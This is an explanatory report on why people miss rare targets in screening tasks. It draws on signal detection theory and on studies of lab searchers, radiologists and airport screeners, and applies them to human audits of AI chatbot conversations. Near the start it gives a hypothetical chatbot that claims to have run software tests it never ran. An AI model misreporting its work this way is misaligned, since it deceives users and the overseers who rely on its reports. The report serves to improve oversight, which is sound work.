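# Missing Rare Targets in Screening Tasks, and What It Means for Audits of AI Misbehavior

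## Prevalence, misses and the reviewer's threshold

People searching for something miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare than when they are common. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Psychologists established it in laboratory experiments on visual search and have since studied it among airport security screeners and radiologists who read mammograms. It matters wherever people look through a great deal of harmless material for a few harmful items, as reviewers now do when they read the conversations of AI systems to find misconduct.

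### Two screening tasks

An airport screener has a few seconds to search each bag's X-ray image for a gun, a knife or part of a bomb among overlapping shapes. The screener can let the bag through or stop it so that a colleague can open it.

Suppose a reviewer at a company that runs an AI chatbot is looking for deception in a few thousand conversations, drawn at random from the millions that users held last month. The reviewer reads them one at a time and either clears each one or flags it for a closer look. In one conversation, the chatbot claims to have run software tests that it never ran. In nearly all the others, it fixes a spreadsheet formula, drafts a letter or explains a tax form.

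The baggage screener and the reviewer of AI conversations both look for a few targets in a stream of items, and both must flag or clear every item. They also rarely learn about the targets they miss. A colleague who opens a harmless bag discovers the screener's error, but when the screener lets a gun through, usually nobody at the belt finds out. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes the same problem in medicine, where a patient whose disease the radiologist missed may walk out of the clinic, and the researcher who wants to count such errors never hears of it. The jobs differ in that a conversation can take minutes to read, and people agree more readily on what counts as a gun than on what counts as deception.

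In a misbehavior audit, people read a sample of an AI system's real conversations or action logs to find cases of misconduct or estimate how many there are. (An action log records what the system did while working with tools, such as the commands it ran, the files it changed and the messages it sent.) Auditors have reason to expect few cases, because most people bring ordinary requests to a chatbot, which offer little occasion for deceit. Developers also train their systems against the misconduct they know about and test for it before release, so real use should contain only what they missed. Auditors can't be certain that cases are rare, though, since an audit is one of the few ways to measure this. The number of cases also depends on what auditors count as misconduct, and if they count every overconfident answer as deception, cases will not be rare.

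### Counting hits and misses

Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. Suppose that a reviewer reads 1,000 conversations, 10 of which contain a deceptive reply, so that prevalence is 1%. The reviewer can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and the count at the end of the week might look like this:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a target | 8 hits | 2 misses | 10 |
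| Harmless | 99 false alarms | 891 correct rejections | 990 |

The hit rate is the share of real targets that the reviewer catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining share, here 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10%.

The hit rate does not mathematically depend on prevalence. If 500 of the 1,000 conversations contained a target and the reviewer read exactly as before, there would be 400 hits and the hit rate would still be 80%. The hit rate does tend to fall when targets become rare, but that is an empirical finding about people. Prevalence also affects how precisely the two rates can be measured. With ten targets, one more hit raises the hit rate by ten percentage points, while one more false alarm raises the false alarm rate by about a tenth of a point.

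The share of all items that the reviewer judges correctly is a poor guide. It is 89.9% in the table, but a reviewer who cleared all 1,000 conversations without opening one would score 99%.

One per cent is a high prevalence by the standards of real screening. Wolfe puts breast cancer at three or four cases for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Officers of the US Transportation Security Administration stopped 6,678 firearms at airport checkpoints in 2024, or 7.4 for every million people screened (TSA, 2025). They screened over 2 billion carry-on items that year (TSA, 2025), so they found a gun in roughly three of every million items. The true prevalence is higher, because these figures exclude the guns that officers missed. Screeners also look for things other than firearms. In most laboratory experiments on visual search, by contrast, half of the images contain a target.

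Experienced prevalence is the share of targets among the items a particular reviewer sees, and it can differ from the prevalence in the whole. If a supervisor slips 50 known cases of deception into the pile of 1,000, nearly 6% of the items the reviewer sees are targets, even though the chatbot is no more deceptive than before.

### Skill and readiness to flag

Two reviewers who read the same conversations may have different hit rates because one is better at telling a lie from an honest mistake. Or they may be equally good at that, but one flags on slight suspicion while the other waits until the case is clear. The hit rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Psychologists do so with signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s.

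The theory starts from an observation that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner. He noticed that someone who repeatedly compares an 18-gram weight with a 20-gram weight will occasionally feel the lighter one as heavier, and he attributed this to random noise in the nervous system rather than guessing. Similarly, a reviewer feels some suspicion about every conversation, and the amount varies. Deceptive conversations arouse more suspicion on average, but some harmless ones look bad and some deceptive ones look innocent. Plotting how often each level of suspicion occurs gives two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless conversations and another, somewhat to the right, for deceptive ones.

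The reviewer has to pick a level of suspicion above which to flag, called the criterion. The hit rate is the share of the target curve above the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve above it. Moving the criterion to the right makes it more conservative and lowers both rates, while moving it to the left makes it more liberal and raises both. Raising the hit rate while lowering the false alarm rate requires reducing the overlap between the curves.

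Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas for both quantities. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, they are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above or below the average. Half the area lies to the left of the average, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the average, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. In a spreadsheet, the function is NORM.S.INV.

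The first formula measures discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". It adds z(H), the distance from the criterion up to the middle of the target curve, to −z(F), the distance from the middle of the harmless curve up to the criterion. The sum is the distance between the two middles, wherever the criterion lies. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell targets from harmless items at all. The position of the criterion is c, measured from the point halfway between the middles of the two curves. A positive c means a conservative criterion, and a negative c means a liberal one.

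A reviewer who flags 84% of deceptive conversations and 16% of harmless ones has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = −½ (1 − 1) = 0, which means no bias toward or against flagging. If the same reviewer, with the same ability to detect deception, starts to demand more evidence, the criterion might rise by one standard deviation to c = 1. The criterion is then at the middle of the target curve, so the hit rate is 50%. It is two standard deviations above the middle of the harmless curve, so the false alarm rate is 2.3%. The first formula still gives d′ = 0 − (−2) = 2, so the reviewer is as skilled as before but now misses half of the deceptive conversations. The table shows this reviewer's expected results for 1,000 conversations, 10 of them deceptive, at three settings of the criterion.

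| Criterion | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Targets missed, of 10 | Harmless items flagged, of 990 | All items judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = −1 (liberal) | 97.7% | 50% | 0.2 | 495 | 50% |
| c = 0 | 84% | 16% | 1.6 | 158 | 84% |
| c = 1 (conservative) | 50% | 2.3% | 5 | 23 | 97% |

A manager who judged this reviewer by the last column would reward the move that let half the deception through.

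Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This disturbed his colleagues, who could not explain it until it emerged that the radiologists were partly using different criteria. The profession then had readers go through all the images with a liberal criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a conservative one.

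Wolfe points out that "sensitivity" usually means d′ in psychology and the hit rate in medicine. In the example above, d′ stayed the same while the hit rate fell from 84% to 50%, so a psychologist could agree that "sensitivity did not change" and a doctor could not. From here on, this report uses "hit rate" and "discriminability" instead. The sign of c also varies between publications. The encyclopedia prints the formula without its minus sign, which gives conservative reviewers negative values of c, and Stanislaw and Todorov name other authors who do the same.

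### Where the criterion ought to sit

It is tempting to treat a conservative criterion as a fault. Whether it is one depends on how common targets are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, derives the criterion that gives the best result on average. Measured from the halfway point, as above, it comes to:

c = (1/d′) × [ln(harmless share ÷ target share) + ln(cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

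where ln is the natural logarithm. If the two mistakes cost the same and prevalence is 50%, both logarithms are zero and the best criterion is c = 0. If prevalence is 1% and the costs remain equal, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 should move to c = 2.3. At that setting the reviewer catches about one target in ten. In 1,000 items there would be nine misses and, on average, half a false alarm, and no other criterion would give so few mistakes in total for a person of that skill. It is barely better than flagging nothing, which produces ten.

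This is absurd as advice because a miss can be much worse than a false alarm. Landy notes that a false alarm at an airport means a closer search and an annoyed passenger, whereas a miss can mean a bomb on a plane, so rarity and the stakes push the best criterion in opposite directions. In the example, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two terms cancel and the best criterion is back at c = 0. An auditor of AI conversations also has to decide, even if only by default, how bad an unnoticed deception is relative to a few minutes of a second reader's time.

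Landy reports that people usually shift their criterion in the direction the formula indicates, but not as far. The shift is still large enough to matter. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 29 publications on visual search and found that people used stricter criteria when targets were rare, with no reliable change in d′.

### What the two numbers leave out

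The formulas for d′ and c assume that both bell curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal width is often doubtful and can't be checked from yes-or-no answers. The reviewer must instead grade each item, say from 1 for "certainly harmless" to 6 for "certainly deceptive". The warning probably applies to AI conversations. Deceptive replies range from blatant to barely noticeable, so the suspicion they arouse may well vary more than the suspicion aroused by harmless ones. In that case d′ would change with the criterion, even if the reviewer's skill stayed the same.

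d′ is also hard to estimate from a small number of targets. If a reviewer catches every target, H is 100%, z(H) is infinite, and d′ has no usable value. The common remedy is to subtract half a hit, so ten catches out of ten count as 95% and a hundred out of a hundred count as 99.5%. At a false alarm rate of 16%, the reviewer with ten targets would get a d′ of about 2.6 and the reviewer with a hundred about 3.6, although neither missed a target.

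Signal detection theory also covers only the decision a reviewer makes after looking. It leaves out the quitting threshold, which is how long or how thoroughly a person searches an item, such as a crowded image or a long text, before calling it clear. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading model of visual search that treats this threshold separately from the amount of evidence a person requires before flagging. A reviewer who clears a long conversation after skimming the first ten exchanges can miss a lie in the thirtieth without ever reading it. This is counted as a miss, just as it would be if the reviewer had read the lie and let it pass.

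## How much more often rare targets are missed

Researchers studying medical images were the first to ask how rarity affects diagnosis, as Caruso and colleagues recount. Early work suggested that low prevalence could bias radiologists' decisions, but laboratory tests with radiologists gave mixed results. Psychologists took up the question with airport baggage in mind, starting with people who had no training in screening.

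### Tools in a noisy picture

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 people look for tools in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs of objects on a speckled background, somewhat like an X-ray of a bag. The participants had to say whether a tool was there, and they earned points and received feedback on their answers. Each display stayed on the screen until they answered, so a tool could not appear and vanish while their attention wandered. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did.

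At 1% prevalence, a participant must view 2,000 displays to see 20 tools. With 12 participants, the 30% miss rate is based on about 240 tools, which is enough to establish a large rise but not its exact size.

When tools are rare, people miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. In 1,000 displays, a 30% miss rate at 1% prevalence means 3 missed tools, while a 7% miss rate at 50% prevalence means 35.

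People seem to miss a rare kind of target more often even when targets in general are common. In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues mixed targets of different rarity in the same session. One kind appeared in 44% of the displays, another in 10% and another in 1%, and participants missed 11%, 25% and 52% of them respectively. About half of the displays contained a target, so it is less likely that participants had stopped trying out of boredom, as they might have when searching 2,000 displays for 20 tools.

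Other experiments have reproduced the result with different images. Two years later the same laboratory used realistic X-rays of baggage, and the miss rate rose from 20% at 50% prevalence to 46% at 2%. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested a much larger group, asking 141 students to find a letter T among 23 misshapen Ls, all turned at random angles. Each student searched a set of 54 displays in which the T appeared 27 times (50%) and a set of 270 in which it also appeared 27 times (10%). Accuracy, scored as the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, averaged 56 percentage points when the T was common and 40 when it was rare.

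That subtraction does not remove the influence of the criterion, which reflects how readily a person flags items. The reviewer in the earlier example, whose d′ was 2 throughout, would score 68 points on this measure with a criterion of 0 (84% minus 16%) and 48 points with a criterion of 1 (50% minus 2.3%). A change of criterion could therefore account for the students' entire 16-point fall.

People also vary widely around these averages. Peltier and Becker describe an earlier experiment with 40 participants in which three people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. Some of this spread is probably luck, since a person who is shown few targets can easily find all or none of them. But in Peltier and Becker's own data, students who did well when the T was common also tended to do well when it was rare (a correlation of 0.67), so some of the differences are real.

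### Below one per cent

Most real screening involves targets much rarer than 1%, and experiments at such low rates are impractical. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a participant would need to search 20,000 displays to meet 20 targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) instead used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for forbidden items ranging from scissors and water bottles to guns and dynamite.

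The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from about 200 million searches in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Thirty of these kinds appeared in less than 0.15% of searches, and players missed them 73% of the time. Players missed items that appeared in more than 1% of searches 8% of the time.

Mitroff and Biggs also fitted a curve to the relation between how often an item appears and how often players find it. The best fit was logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the hit rate by about the same number of percentage points. Frequency accounts for roughly 92% of the variation in detection (adjusted R² = 0.92). Mitroff later reported that his group, which by then had data from about 1.5 billion searches, had replicated the effect several times.

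The study's large size does not fix three weaknesses. It compares different objects with one another, and an object that seldom appears in the game may also be small or hard to recognise. Players also get little practice at finding rare objects. And they are playing for fun, so a miss has no serious consequences for them. Each of these may explain part of the curve's steepness.

The game is also informative about real screening because it separates the rarity of a specific item from the rarity of targets in general. Mitroff and Biggs point out that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, a sign of cancer in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. A radiologist searching for cancer is in practice searching for several signs, some of them ten times rarer than the disease.

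### Radiologists at work

Volunteers and game players do not screen for a living, and their mistakes harm no one. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether professionals responsible for patients also miss targets more often when they are rare. The study took place in the breast screening service of an urban hospital.

Evans and colleagues began with 100 mammograms whose outcomes they knew. Fifty showed a cancer. Some of these were images on which a radiologist had first detected the disease, and others dated from a year or two before the diagnosis, when a radiologist had read them as clear although the cancer is visible in hindsight. The other 50 came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. The researchers gave the cases invented names and numbers and slipped them into the service's ordinary work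 over nine months, slowly enough that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1% of the cases the radiologists read.

Fourteen radiologists, with 5 to 30 years of experience, read the inserted cases along with everything else. They had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported noticing that an inserted case was out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment. The table compares the two settings. Its last two rows give d′ and c, calculated from the two rows above them.

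| | In the clinic | In the test session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Readers | 14, with one reader for each inserted case | 6, each reading all 100 cases |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ (calculated) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c (calculated) | +0.16 | −0.28 |

The difference in misses is statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms is not. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. In the test session, at least one of the six readers found each of those 15, and all six found seven of them, so none was impossible to see.

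The criterion moved in the expected direction, from slightly liberal in the test session to slightly conservative in the clinic. The calculated d′ was also lower in the clinic, which would mean that the radiologists were worse at telling cancers from normal tissue there. But with only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, each read once in the clinic, a gap of 0.4 in d′ could easily be due to chance. The small sample also makes the clinical miss rate of 30% imprecise, with a plausible range of about 19% to 44%.

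A more serious difficulty is that the clinic and the test session differed in much more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this but say they could not avoid it. If they had raised the share of cancers in the clinic even to 10%, the radiologists would have noticed at once that something was wrong. A laboratory session at 1% would have required 4,950 normal mammograms to accompany 50 cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation, at least, cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder in the clinic, where they believe that the patients are real.

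That is a fair answer on motivation, but the two settings differ in other ways. People who know that a researcher will score their answers may read with unusual care, whatever the prevalence. They may also suspect that an experiment contains more cancers than a normal day's work, and the effect of that expectation is hard to separate from the effect of prevalence itself. Evans and colleagues also could not choose which radiologist saw which case in the clinic, so they had to treat the whole practice as a single reader. The pattern held among the six radiologists who took part in both settings, but those six had read only 41% of the inserted cases.

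Laboratory evidence from radiologists fits a change of criterion. Evans and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Gur and others in which prevalence did not affect how well radiologists could separate abnormal images from normal ones across all possible criteria. Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence.

### Newly trained airport screeners

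Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 newly trained officers on five sets of X-ray images of bags that might contain guns, knives or bombs. Half the bags in the fourth set held a target, compared with no more than 5% in the other sets. The officers detected a larger share of the targets in the fourth set than when targets were rare. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the improvement lasted into the fifth set, when targets were rare again.

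This study avoids the main problem with the mammography study, since the same officers did the same task in the same setting throughout. But the fourth set differed from the low-prevalence sets in more than prevalence. Officers received trial-level feedback in the fourth set but not in the low-prevalence sets, and they had already practised on three sets. Practice would be expected to raise d′, meaning that people get better at recognising weapons. Caruso and colleagues, who discuss this experiment, instead describe the change as a move to a more liberal criterion, which is harder to attribute to practice. The experiment therefore supports a prevalence effect in trained officers, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be if only prevalence had changed.

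High miss rates among professionals are not, alone, evidence of the low-prevalence effect. Peltier and Becker cite miss rates of up to 95% among baggage screeners. A researcher would need to know how often the same screeners miss the same weapons when weapons are common before attributing any of those misses to rarity. Well-hidden weapons, poor training or old equipment could cause a high miss rate at any prevalence.

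### Sixty-two comparisons

Results vary between single experiments, and the striking ones may not be typical. Caruso and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed experiments in English that tested visual search at both low prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%). They screened 1,948 articles and found 62 usable comparisons in 29 publications. Of the studies described above, the pool includes only the 2007 experiment with baggage X-rays, so the pooled result is largely independent of them.

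The meta-analysis combined experiments that used different tasks by expressing each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. Each difference is the medium-prevalence value minus the low-prevalence value, so a negative g for the criterion means that people demanded more evidence when targets were rare.

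For the criterion, g was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. Psychologists usually count 0.8 as a large effect, so this one is very large. If criteria follow a bell curve, the average person searching for rare targets is more conservative than about 96% of people searching for common ones. For d′, g was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37. This interval includes zero, so Caruso and colleagues found no reliable sign that rarity makes people worse at telling targets from harmless items.

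The increase in misses that corresponds to a g of −1.80 depends on how much people's criteria vary. If the standard deviation of c is 0.3, the shift is 0.54, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who began at c = 0 would go from catching 84% of targets to catching 68%. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the shift is 0.9 and the hit rate falls to 54%. These examples are hypothetical, but the drops are of the same order as those in the individual experiments.

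Caruso and colleagues then checked whether features of the experiments predicted the size of the shift. It was larger when the two prevalence levels were further apart and when participants received feedback on each trial. It did not differ reliably between novices and professionals (radiologists or airport security officers), or between medical images, simulated baggage, everyday objects and letters. Time limits made no reliable difference either. They had too little data on searches for simple shapes to draw a conclusion.

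The result for professionals agrees with the studies of radiologists and airport officers, and it is evidence against the idea that training protects people. It doesn't show that experts and novices are equally affected, because a comparison with limited data can miss a real difference. The result for image type is also less certain, because an earlier meta-analysis (Horowitz, 2017) of 37 comparisons from 13 publications found a smaller shift for simulated baggage and a larger one for shapes. Caruso and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their larger set of studies and to a statistical method that accounts for related results from the same publication.

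### How far the pooled figure can be trusted

Larger and more precise experiments in the pool found smaller shifts. This could be because researchers tended to publish small experiments only when the results were dramatic, in which case −1.80 overstates the shift. It could also be because small and large experiments used different tasks. Caruso and colleagues favour the second explanation and add that unpublished results are unlikely to overturn the finding. They estimate that a new experiment would produce a g between −3.50 and −0.10, which is entirely on the conservative side.

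The direction of the effect looks secure, but its size is less certain because the range comes from the same published experiments whose selection is in doubt. The range is also wide, from almost no shift in people's criteria to a very large one, so the pooled average is a poor forecast for any particular screening task.

Caruso and colleagues found roughly 140 comparisons that met their conditions but could use fewer than half, mostly because the original publications did not report enough detail to calculate d′ and c. The excluded comparisons might have shown a different average shift.

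The pool also contains little data on the prevalence levels that matter most in practice. Most of its low-prevalence conditions lie between 2% and 5%, and the definition of low prevalence excludes anything below 1%. Breast cancer among women who come for screening and guns in carry-on bags are both rarer than that.

Extrapolating from the pool gives a very different answer from the phone game. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew roughly linearly with the gap between the two prevalence levels, by about 0.05 in g for each percentage point. Compared with a 50% condition, a drop from 1% to 0.1% widens the gap from 49 points to 49.9, which would add about 0.05 to the shift. Nearly all of the shift would therefore have occurred by the time prevalence reached 1%. On Mitroff and Biggs's logarithmic curve, the same drop reduces hits by as much as the drop from 10% to 1%, and detection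 keeps getting worse as targets become rarer.

The two analyses do not strictly contradict each other, because one measures the criterion and the other measures the hit rate. But for a target that occurs once in a thousand items, the straight line gives an optimistic forecast and the curve gives a grim one. Ordinary laboratory experiments can hardly settle the matter for extremely rare targets. American airport officers find guns in about three of every million carry-on items, and at that rate a participant would have to search nearly seven million images to see 20 guns.

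## Why rare targets are missed

The pooled experiments show that people's criteria become stricter when targets are rare, while their d′ hardly changes. Different faults can produce this same pattern of answers. One reviewer may demand more proof, another may stop reading halfway, and another may press the wrong key. Reducing misses requires knowing which of these is happening, because telling people to slow down does little for someone who looked at the target and dismissed it.

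### Demanding more evidence

The simplest explanation is that people do roughly what the formula for the best criterion recommends. The formula follows from comparing two expected costs. Let p be the prevalence and x the suspicion an item arouses, measured from halfway between the middles of the two bell curves. Let T(x) and N(x) be the heights of the target curve and the harmless curve at x. Clearing the item has an expected cost proportional to p × T(x) × (cost of a miss), and flagging it has one proportional to (1 − p) × N(x) × (cost of a false alarm). The reviewer should flag when clearing would cost more, which is when:

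T(x)/N(x) > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For two normal curves of equal width, T(x)/N(x) equals e to the power d′ × x. Taking logarithms and dividing by d′ gives the earlier formula for c.

Rarity matters less when targets are easy to recognise, because the formula divides by d′. At 1% prevalence and equal costs, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who uses the best criterion catches only about 10% of targets, but one with a d′ of 4 catches about 80%.

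If a stricter criterion causes people to miss rare targets, hits and false alarms should both fall as targets become rarer, while sensitivity (d′) stays the same. Peltier and Becker's results fit this prediction. When 141 students searched for a T among misshapen Ls, the hit rate fell from 58% at 50% prevalence to 40% at 10%, and the false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.3 at 50% prevalence and 2.4 at 10%, and to a criterion (c) that rises from 0.9 to 1.5.

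Part of the drop in hit rate at low prevalence may come from guessing. A person who has searched a difficult display and found nothing can still guess, and the sensible guess depends on how common targets have been. *Prevalence-based decisions undermine visual search* (2013) reports that participants answered "present" more often when the search was hard and when prevalence was high. A similar pattern appeared in an experiment that contained no targets at all. Lucky guesses therefore raise the hit rate more when targets are common than when they are rare.

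### An error or a sensible response

If people are following the formula, it is odd to call their misses errors. A student in a laboratory loses nothing by overlooking a letter T, and can be right most of the time by reporting no target on nearly every trial. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward diminishes the low-prevalence effect, as expected if people weigh the consequences of a miss.

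However, Landy reports that people shift their criterion less than the formula recommends. Between 50% and 10% prevalence, the students' c rose by about 0.5, while the formula recommends a rise of a little over 0.9. The radiologists Evans and colleagues studied shifted even less. Their c rose by 0.44 between the test session and the clinic, while the formula recommends a rise of nearly 3 for someone of their skill if the costs stay the same.

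We can also use the formula in reverse, to find how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a given criterion to be the best one. The radiologists' criterion in the clinic would be ideal if missing a cancer were about 80 times as bad as flagging a healthy woman. That ratio is defensible, and if we accept it, a radiologist who missed 30% of the cancers was using the right criterion. In the test session, the same calculation gives a ratio of less than 2. The radiologists may have cared less about invented patients, or they may not adjust to prevalence in the way the formula describes. We can't tell which from the hit rates and false alarm rates in the two settings.

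Whether a miss is an error therefore depends partly on whose losses are counted. A false alarm may affect the screener immediately, by delaying the queue or irritating a colleague, while a miss may never affect them. A criterion that suits the screener can then be bad for passengers. The calculation also assumes that a screener who missed a target saw it and judged it, which is often untrue.

### Stopping the search sooner

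Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence affects both the criterion people apply to each item and their quitting threshold. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence from each item and give up searching sooner. Giving up sooner would explain why they answer "absent" faster, which a stricter criterion alone does not.

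Wolfe and Van Wert tested a rival explanation, that people fall into a rhythm of answering "absent" and make mistakes because they go too fast. They put a target in 98% of simulated bags, which should have made the constant "present" answers hasty if rhythm were the cause. Those answers did not speed up, but the rare "absent" answers became much slower and false alarms rose.

In another experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert gradually raised and lowered prevalence during the session. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time to find a target did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that models with only one overall criterion do not fit these results.

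People appear to learn when to give up a search from how long targets usually take to find. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes experiments that tracked participants' eyes and secretly inserted a target partway through the search. When targets appeared earliest, at about two seconds, people gave up on empty displays more than three seconds (25%) sooner than in a control experiment without insertions. They also inspected fewer items than when targets appeared at four seconds. If this carries over to screening, a run of easy finds would teach people to stop before they reach the harder targets.

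Stopping early can be sensible too. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues prove that for simple two-way choices, some trade-off between speed and accuracy always gives the most reward per unit of time. Suppose that a conversation takes four minutes to read and a deceptive reply is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Reading the last minute finds a deception in one in 8 conversations if half of them contain one, and in one in 400 if 1% do. A reviewer who wants to find as many cases as possible in a working day loses nothing by skipping that minute and opening another conversation. But they will miss a quarter of the deceptions in the conversations they open, which is a serious fault if the purpose is to count them.

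The wish to save time does not fully explain why people answer "absent" sooner when targets are rare. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) kept each display on the screen for six seconds whatever the participant pressed, so answering early saved no time. People still answered "absent" sooner when 10% of displays held a target (3.9 seconds) than when 40% did (4.2 seconds), but the difference was small and barely significant on a one-sided test.

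Researchers have also tried to make people search more thoroughly, with little success. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, divided displays so that participants had fewer items to search at a time, but the low-prevalence effect remained. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports experiments in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, without improving their search.

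### Never looked at, or looked at and not recognised

Eye tracking helps separate these causes because it shows where a person looked before answering. If the person never looked at the target, the miss is a search error. If they looked at it and still answered "absent", it is an identification error. A stricter criterion should produce more identification errors, and early quitting should produce more search errors.

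Search errors can also come from poor guidance. Items that share a colour or shape with the target draw a person's gaze early. If rarity weakens that pull, a person may inspect as many items as before and still miss the target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers measure guidance in baggage images by recording whether the gaze reaches the target, how soon it does, and how many harmless objects it visits. To study recognition, they record how long a person takes to identify a target after looking at it, and how often the person succeeds.

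In laboratory searches for letters, most misses are search errors, meaning the person never looks at the target. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which these errors made up 76% of misses at 10% prevalence. The share is lower for mammograms. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that radiologists never looked at the area around the cancer in more than one-third of their misses, and *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* gives 24% to 36%. Both estimates draw on the same older studies, so they do not confirm each other, but they suggest that in most missed cancers the radiologist did look at the right place. These figures describe misses in general and don't show which kind of error increases when targets are rare.

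Experimenters can test for a failure of recognition by showing images one after another in the same spot, so that participants have no search to cut short. Becker and colleagues note that participants still miss rare targets more often under these conditions. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) combined this method with eye tracking in four experiments to test whether misses come from perception or from quitting early and pressing the wrong key, and its title points to perception.

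People can also miss a clearly visible target by chance. *Errors in visual search*, a 2024 study, suggests that such misses may be almost entirely random, so the same person might well find the target on another attempt. When targets were hard to see, more of the misses were consistent across attempts.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, used eye tracking to test quitting, criterion and guidance separately. Thirty-two students looked for a T or an O among 24 items, half of them resembling a T and half an O. In one block, the researchers added known targets, which raised experienced prevalence, and made 80% of the additions the same letter. The results were as follows:

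| What the researchers measured | What a change in it would indicate | Without added targets | With added targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items inspected before a correct "absent" answer | Quitting threshold | 16.5 of 24 | 16.8 of 24 |
| Targets looked at but not recognised | Criterion | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Targets never looked at | Guidance or quitting | 17.8% | 12.5% |

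Students answered that a display had no target after inspecting about two-thirds of it, whether or not the researchers had added targets. But with added targets, they less often missed a target because they hadn't looked at it. Their first dozen or so glances also favoured items that resembled the more frequently added letter. These results suggest that added targets guided students' attention. However, this was one small experiment on making targets more common, and two earlier experiments in the same paper found slower "absent" answers with added targets, as a higher quitting threshold would produce. Eye tracking measures how much people inspected more directly than response times do, but this result does not rule out a change in quitting in other tasks.

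### Pressing the wrong key

People may also find a rare target and report it as absent. After hundreds of "absent" answers in a row, they can press the usual key before taking in what they saw. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among up to 18 photographs of objects. The photographs did not overlap, and answers took less than three seconds on average. Only half of the participants could reverse their previous answer, by pressing a key during the next display. Nobody received feedback.

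| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction allowed: misses | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| No correction allowed: false alarms | 0.70% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| No correction allowed: d′ (calculated) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| No correction allowed: c (calculated) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Correction allowed: misses before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction allowed: misses after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

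A rise in c does not by itself show that people demand more evidence before answering "present". In the group that could not correct their answers, d′ stayed constant and c rose as targets became rarer, which is the pattern a stricter criterion would produce. But when people could change their answers, they recovered more than half of the tools they had missed at 2% prevalence, so they had noticed those tools and pressed "absent" too quickly. A habit of pressing "absent" also makes accidental "present" answers rarer, so hits and false alarms fall together, as they would if people demanded more evidence.

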